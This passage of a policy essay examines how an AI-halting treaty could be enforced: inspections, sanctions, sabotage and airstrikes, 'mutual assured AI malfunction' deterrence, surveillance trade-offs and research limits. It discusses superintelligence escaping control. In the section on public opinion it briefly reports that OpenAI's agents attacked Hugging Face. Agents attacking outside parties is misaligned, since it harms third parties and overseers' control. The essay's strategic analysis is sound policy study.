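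If China was not satisfied with the explanation or did not want to wait for one, it could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved, the United States would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search anyone leaving. But the Council's two founding members each have a veto, so the United States could block the inspection.

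The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI treaty with a two-member council could not copy this rule, because neither member could vote. It could instead let each country demand a fixed number of inspections that nobody can refuse. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. That limit prevents harassment, but it also encourages the use of decoys. If the United States hid a violation in one of 200 equally suspicious buildings, inspecting 20 of them at random would have a 10% chance of including the right one.

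Suppose inspectors do get in and find 10,000 chips with freshly wiped memory, and the staff say they were modelling the weather. The Council would have to decide whether this was a violation, and the United States could again refuse to agree. China might have better evidence, such as an employee's report, but sharing it could expose the employee.

Switching off the chips until the Council settles the dispute could discourage stalling. The draft requires this at declared data centres when inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. If the rule also covered suspected sites, a guilty country would gain nothing by stalling, and an innocent one would lose perhaps a week of computing.

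### From lost chips to airstrikes

If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Governments could also act on their own. The table lists the main responses, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who could order it | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the evidence | Any government | American photographs of missiles in Cuba, 1962 | May expose spies or their methods |
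| Extra inspections | The Executive Council | Iran's 2015 nuclear deal | Needs the accused country's cooperation |
| Stopping chip supplies | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | American export controls since 2022 | Leaves the country with the chips it has |
| Sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes | The UN Security Council or individual governments | North Korea | Slow, and some countries ignore them |
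| Cyber sabotage | A single government | Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges | May only delay the project |
| Seizing or bombing the chips | A single government | Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | May start a war |

The milder measures work best against small countries. Scher points out that UN resolutions require almost every country to enforce sanctions on North Korea, and that many do. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons anyway. The United States and China have much larger economies, and each can veto sanctions in the Security Council. Cutting off chip supplies would also take years to have full effect, because a country could keep using its existing chips until they wore out.

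The draft calls sabotage, seizure and military strikes "Protective Actions". A single member could take them without the Council's approval if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and state the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

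Under these rules, China would need American consent to inspect the building in Nevada but not to bomb it. This gives a worried government a reason to skip the safer step. Scher and colleagues defend writing force into the treaty because it makes the threat clearer and lets members agree on rules against abuse. But a country that had just been attacked would have to keep its promise not to retaliate when it would least want to. The attack might also be a mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, although UN inspectors working in the country had found no stockpiles.

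A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other countries could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving in order to race would probably refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Using the switches would be much safer than bombing, but either country could also use them against the other in an unrelated conflict.

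### Yudkowsky on airstrikes

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a broken moratorium. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that made large training runs less likely.

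This follows from his belief that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. In an online discussion of the essay, a reader who put the risk at about 1% said the proposals were "deranged" at that level of risk but would not be at 50%. Another replied that 1% of the world's population is 80 million people.

A rough calculation shows how much a strike's expected death toll depends on the target. If a strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people, it causes 20 million deaths on average. With 8 billion people alive, the strike would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives as it takes. Against a nuclear power, the chance of war might be 20%, and the strike would have to lower the risk by 5 points. If the country could rebuild elsewhere, one strike might lower the risk by much less.

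### Threatening to disable a rival's project

States might make such threats without any treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (Google's former chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's project before it reached superintelligence. It might first secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres, and finally bomb them. If both sides expected this, neither would try to gain dominance through AI.

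Critics doubt that states could agree on when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas even METR's staff inside Anthropic could only roughly measure the speed of the company's research.

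A foreign government would see even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the scheme assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also think the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses a line unless inspections already let it see the crossing. To get inspections, the state might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look more like blackmail.

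Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In war games about AI, the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both have continued, but more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data centres are too large and hot to move underground easily, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies protected the data centres anyway, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

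The most serious objection is that an attack could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, a threat that might deter China from attempting sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. That is a good answer if states would attack anyway, but if they would not, announcing the scheme could make attacks more likely.

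In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the scheme works as described. The same estimates give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

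MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of large clusters. Both are easier for outsiders to see, and an attack at that stage would leave a larger margin for error. But states would then have to give up many useful systems along with the dangerous ones.

### How large the penalty must be

A threat from a treaty or a rival deters cheating only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. If the gain is 10 and the chance of detection is 67%, as in the earlier example with five ways of catching a covert project, the penalty must exceed 10 / 0.67, or about 15.

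A country that cheats may also doubt that it will be punished, perhaps because it has a veto or because other countries fear a war. Its expected loss is the chance of detection, times the chance of punishment if detected, times the penalty. In the table, the chance of detection stays at 67%.

| What the cheater expects | Gain | Chance of punishment if detected | Penalty needed (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
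| A modest gain and certain punishment | 10 | 100% | 15 |
| A modest gain, with punishment in doubt | 10 | 50% | 30 |
| A modest gain and almost no punishment | 10 | 10% | 150 |
| A decisive advantage and certain punishment | 1,000 | 100% | 1,500 |
| A decisive advantage, with punishment in doubt | 1,000 | 50% | 3,000 |

The most a government can lose is its own overthrow. If that counts as a loss of 100, no penalty would deter it in the last two rows, even if detection were certain. Punishment alone therefore cannot deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance.

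Stopping the project in time works better, because the cheater then gains nothing. A cheater that stood to gain 1,000 and faced a penalty of 100 would hold back if it thought others had at least a 91% chance of catching and stopping it. That chance would be hard to reach with sabotage, which may only delay the project.

Stopping the project without further penalty would be a weak deterrent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a country loses its project whether it halts voluntarily or is attacked. It may as well try, since it risks little more than the money it spends. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending the project would be expensive, and that ignoring repeated warnings would justify a harsher response. Their answer relies on punishment as well as sabotage, so it brings back the risk of escalation.

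False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If innocent countries had a 20% chance of being penalized, cheating would raise that chance by only 47 percentage points, and the penalty needed in the table's first row would rise from 15 to 21.

Governments could also try to reduce the gain from a violation. A leader who believed that superintelligence would escape control would see little advantage in building it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. If countries expected their defences to survive a rival's breakthrough, they would have less reason to attack first,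 and the rival would gain less from the breakthrough. But the strategy also aims to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so it might prevent a war over AI without slowing AI development.

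## How much control over people restraint would need

A government that signed an AI treaty would have to enforce it on its own citizens as well as watch its rivals. Supporters of restraint tend to picture inspectors in a few large data centres, while opponents picture police searching laptops. They are imagining different levels of coercion, of which there are roughly four:

1. Ordinary regulation, in which the government tells companies what they may build and sends inspectors to check. American slaughterhouses, for example, cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site.
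2. Research limits, which restrict what specialists may study or publish, as American law does with nuclear secrets.
3. Mass surveillance, in which the government monitors everyone, including people it has no reason to suspect.
4. Authoritarian rule, in which courts, voters and the press can no longer restrain the government.

Surveillance makes authoritarian rule easier to establish and harder to end, although a democracy can also practise mass surveillance and an authoritarian government may leave its AI companies alone. The table shows how much control each kind of restraint would probably need.

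| Restraint | Whose work or property it affects | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting research through grants and company decisions | Funders and researchers who agree to it | None, unless it comes with a limit on general AI |
| Waiting periods and caps on research compute | A handful of large companies | Ordinary regulation |
| A halt lasting a few years | Owners of large chip clusters | Mostly ordinary regulation |
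| A halt lasting decades | Tens of thousands of researchers as well | Research limits |
| A halt that continues after home computers can train dangerous AI | Anyone with a good computer | Mass surveillance, or strict control of consumer chips |

None of these needs authoritarian rule. A longer halt needs more control, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system requires.

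### The case that restraint leads to surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument then goes roughly as follows:

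1. If technology keeps developing, someone may discover an easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. Some people will use it whatever the punishment. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide.
3. Secrecy won't hold, because other people will rediscover the method, and the materials may be everywhere.
4. Governments therefore have to catch each of these people beforehand, which means watching everyone.
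5. A single country that refuses to watch its citizens endangers all the others, so some global authority has to be able to compel it.

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output. Governments would have to build it in advance, because they might get only days or hours of warning.

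Bostrom does not recommend the freedom tag. He calls the hypothesis an open question and leaves it to others to weigh the arguments overall. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, there might be no other country left to show a better way.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is less reassuring for AI than for bombs, because someone who trained a dangerous system at home might only be hoping to make money. The essay also questions the assumption that technology will keep developing. Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to try to stop all technological research, but that it can make sense to give up especially dangerous lines of it. Restraining AI research could then avoid the need for the freedom tag.

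Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks fear of technology could bring about a tyranny. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* reports that he told the *New York Times* that one-world governance is the "default political solution" to existential risks. d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes him calling a one-world state "another type of a bad singularity" that people should also worry about. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II Apocalypse Now*, the host read him Bostrom's statement that the world needs "effective global governance". Thiel replied that the post-war slogan "one world or none" and the religious choice of "Antichrist or Armageddon" are somehow the same.

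In a 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe, Thiel describes the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety. In their account, AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky are the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires", because they help build the treaties and moratoriums he would later use to rule. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. He adds that nobody can discuss in good faith whether a rule is well designed if its supporters serve the Antichrist.

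Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, and his worry makes sense without the theology. Frightened people may give an institution powers that it keeps after the fear has passed. But the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years without becoming a world government. It does its work by monitoring uranium and plutonium rather than people. An AI agency could work similarly if it only had to monitor large clusters of chips, but not if it had to monitor home computers.

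Libertarian critics think AI bans already go too far. The Internet Governance Project writes that a pause would not work, but that if it did, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. The magazine Reason points out that under the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate AI research, which the bill's sponsors say today's models have. The criminal penalties cover both reckless and deliberate violations. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* compares the maximum sentence to the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

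The ban on possession may be the most intrusive part. If a model that anyone can download had one of the six traits, everyone with a copy would be breaking the law. The police would have to know what is on people's computers to enforce the ban fully. Congress could avoid this by applying the ban only to companies or to large clusters.

Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

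### Few chipmakers, few researchers

Supporters of restraint reply that governments already control dangerous goods without watching everyone, for example by licensing explosives and inspecting nuclear plants. AI chips come from even fewer sites. As long as a dangerous system requires thousands of these chips, a government can enforce a halt by regulating the companies that make and own them.

Research limits would also affect few people directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and say many people think only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Governments could pay some of these researchers to do something else. In 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work so that they would not sell their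 skills abroad. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about 2% of Nvidia's annual sales.

The draft treaty would also include punishment. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that countries might treat deliberately building superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such a law would be harsh, but it would threaten far fewer people than a law against possessing a model.

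They concede that governments could misuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training runs and track researchers, but they expect much more authoritarianism without a treaty. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power forever.

This reply is aimed at people who think somebody could control a superintelligence. MIRI itself expects a superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, including its owners. Readers who find either outcome likely may see some extra government power over chips as a minor concern by comparison. Those who expect AI to improve gradually, with many competing owners, have less reason to accept that power.

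### When one home computer is enough

Watching only chip factories and large data centres works until small computers can do the same job. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. A good consumer chip, running at 10^14 operations a second, performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so it would need about 3,300 years. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the number of years until one chip could train the system within a year is

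t = ln(10^25 / (3 × 10^21)) / ln(g) = ln(3,333) / ln(g).

The table also gives the time for 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, running at 40% of full speed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one consumer chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Threefold | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Twofold | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| 1.2-fold (if a ban cut research effort to a tenth) | 21 | 44 |

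If governments limited chips but allowed research to continue at the sixfold rate, they would have less than five years before they had to monitor home computers or give up the halt. Research limits that cut that rate to twofold would add about seven years, and a much stricter ban might add forty. Supporters of a long halt must therefore choose between restricting tens of thousands of specialists soon and monitoring everyone who has a home computer later. Scher and colleagues prefer the first, partly because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers.

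Opponents of restraint face the same problem, because home computers become dangerous just as quickly if nobody limits research. Frightened governments may then demand the surveillance that libertarians fear. Opponents have to hope that defences will improve fast enough, perhaps with the help of AI, or that an AI system on a home computer would not be very dangerous by then.

Several of the assumptions may be wrong. Nobody knows whether 10^25 FLOP is enough for a catastrophe. Many models since GPT-4 have probably used more than that in training, and none has caused a catastrophe. If a dangerous system took 10^27 FLOP to train, a consumer chip would need another 2.6 years of progress at the sixfold rate, or 6.6 years at the twofold rate.

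Algorithms may also stop improving long before they become 3,333 times as efficient. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI does, which suggests that algorithms could improve a lot. But this doesn't prove that 3 × 10^21 FLOP would be enough. Estimates of the human brain's computing power vary enormously, but at 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 10^24 operations by the age of 30, which is still 300 times as many as the consumer chip could provide.

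A home computer's chip also holds much less data than a large model needs. A system that took a year to train on it would probably run slowly too, and one slow copy is less worrying than the 10,000 fast copies a company might run.

Other errors would bring the date forward. If consumer chips became 30% faster every year, the 11.7 years in the table would shrink to 8.5. At the sixfold rate, a hundred people who pooled their chips and found a way to train over the internet could succeed after two years. And if someone stole or published a dangerous model, other people wouldn't have to train it and would only need computers good enough to run it.

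Before resorting to surveillance, governments could make manufacturers restrict the chips. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency. A little over a year later, miners had software that completely removed the limit. A restriction built into the hardware might last longer, but it would not affect chips people already own.

Monitoring those chips would intrude on many innocent people. If software on 500 million home computers looked for forbidden training and wrongly reported one in 10,000 owners a year, the police would have to investigate 50,000 innocent people annually. A skilled violator could avoid being reported by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

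### Research limits as limits on speech

Limiting research avoids those searches but restricts what scientists may tell each other. Scientists have sometimes kept secrets without a law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back results that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one of these results, that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

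American law later made nuclear secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

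The government also treated encryption as a weapon for decades, partly to preserve its own ability to spy, according to the Internet Governance Project. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and learned that he would need an arms exporter's licence to publish it. He sued, and in the 1990s federal courts in California agreed that his source code was speech. But the appeal judges did not extend this to the version that only machines read. The government loosened its rules before the Supreme Court could take the case, so the case set no binding precedent.

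Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A law requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model could therefore survive in court if Congress clearly authorised it and companies had a fair way to appeal. They worry more that the agency in charge would write its rules too slowly.

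Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. Courts would treat it as a "prior restraint", meaning the government stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Judges presume prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

An ordinary AI paper would probably fail that test. If a hundred papers contributed equally to a sixfold yearly gain, each would make training only about 1.8% more efficient. No single paper would pose an immediate threat, although a few years of such papers might make home computers dangerous. A government lawyer might have a stronger case against one big discovery, like the transformer, but would have to recognise it before publication. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, because the US Constitution takes precedence over treaties.

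Legal scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what AI models write. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that this output belongs in less protected categories, which would give lawmakers "significant, but not limitless, discretion" over AI safety. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) replies that people have a right to receive information wherever it comes from. A court that agreed with TechFreedom might strike down some limits on releasing models, but it could still let the government restrict the chips used to train them.

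American courts would be much more likely to accept limits on what researchers do than on what they say. The government could forbid large experiments, withdraw public money from certain topics or require a licence to use a large computing cluster. Researchers could still publish their theories, but they would find it harder to learn which ones work. These limits would slow progress less than full secrecy would. Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop their government from classifying research, so a treaty that required secrecy might bind China but be struck down by American courts.

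### Who would control the permitted laboratories

Even a strict halt would leave some people with powerful AI. Companies could keep running their existing models, while newcomers could not train competing ones. Officials would decide which medical laboratories could use large computing clusters, and a government might favour its friends or refuse a licence to a university that had criticised it.

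Armies and spy agencies could end up with the most power. MIRI's draft covers their data centres but would let foreign inspectors see less of the most sensitive ones. If a military laboratory secretly continued research while civilian ones stopped, the halt would have caused a concentration of power instead of preventing one. The same problem would return when the halt ended, because under MIRI's plan a single international project would build superintelligence once that was safe, and whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt gives governments time to design something better than control by one company.

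To limit abuse, they suggest joint control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. Narrow powers are probably the most important. A law could let inspectors count chips and read training code but forbid them to pass anything else they find to the tax office or the police. It could also define forbidden work by what researchers do rather than what they intend.

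Courts could require a warrant before anyone searched a home or read private messages. How well this protected people would depend on how sceptical the judges were. Between 1979 and 2012, the secret US court that approves surveillance for foreign intelligence granted more than 33,000 requests and rejected 11, although it made the government change some of them. An open court that heard from both sides would be a better check. But intelligence agencies often share information on the condition that it isn't passed on, sometimes not even to oversight bodies, so a judge might never see the evidence behind a raid.

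Sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, would force a regular debate but wouldn't guarantee that the law ends. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 2001 and set several of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It kept renewing some of them until March 2020. Sunsets also create a problem for a halt, because a company that knows when the limit will end can stockpile chips and ideas for that day. To address this, legislators could let powers over people, such as compulsory interviews, expire every two years while keeping the limits on large clusters in force.

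### What the public has agreed to

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63% in February, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the chief executives called for a slowdown. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, but opinion seems to have been fairly settled before those events.

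*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

People agree much less about who should oversee AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress. But 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

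These majorities support ordinary regulation, but they are far smaller than Bostrom would want before using mass surveillance. He argues only for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Training a large AI model is not such an act, since about a third of Americans think AI's pace is right or too slow.

People also find it easy to support limits on somebody else. A ban on frontier research would directly restrict a few thousand well-paid people, whom most voters will never meet. That makes the ban easier to pass, and is also a reason for courts to examine it carefully. Monitoring home computers would affect the voters themselves, and people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast have not agreed to be monitored.
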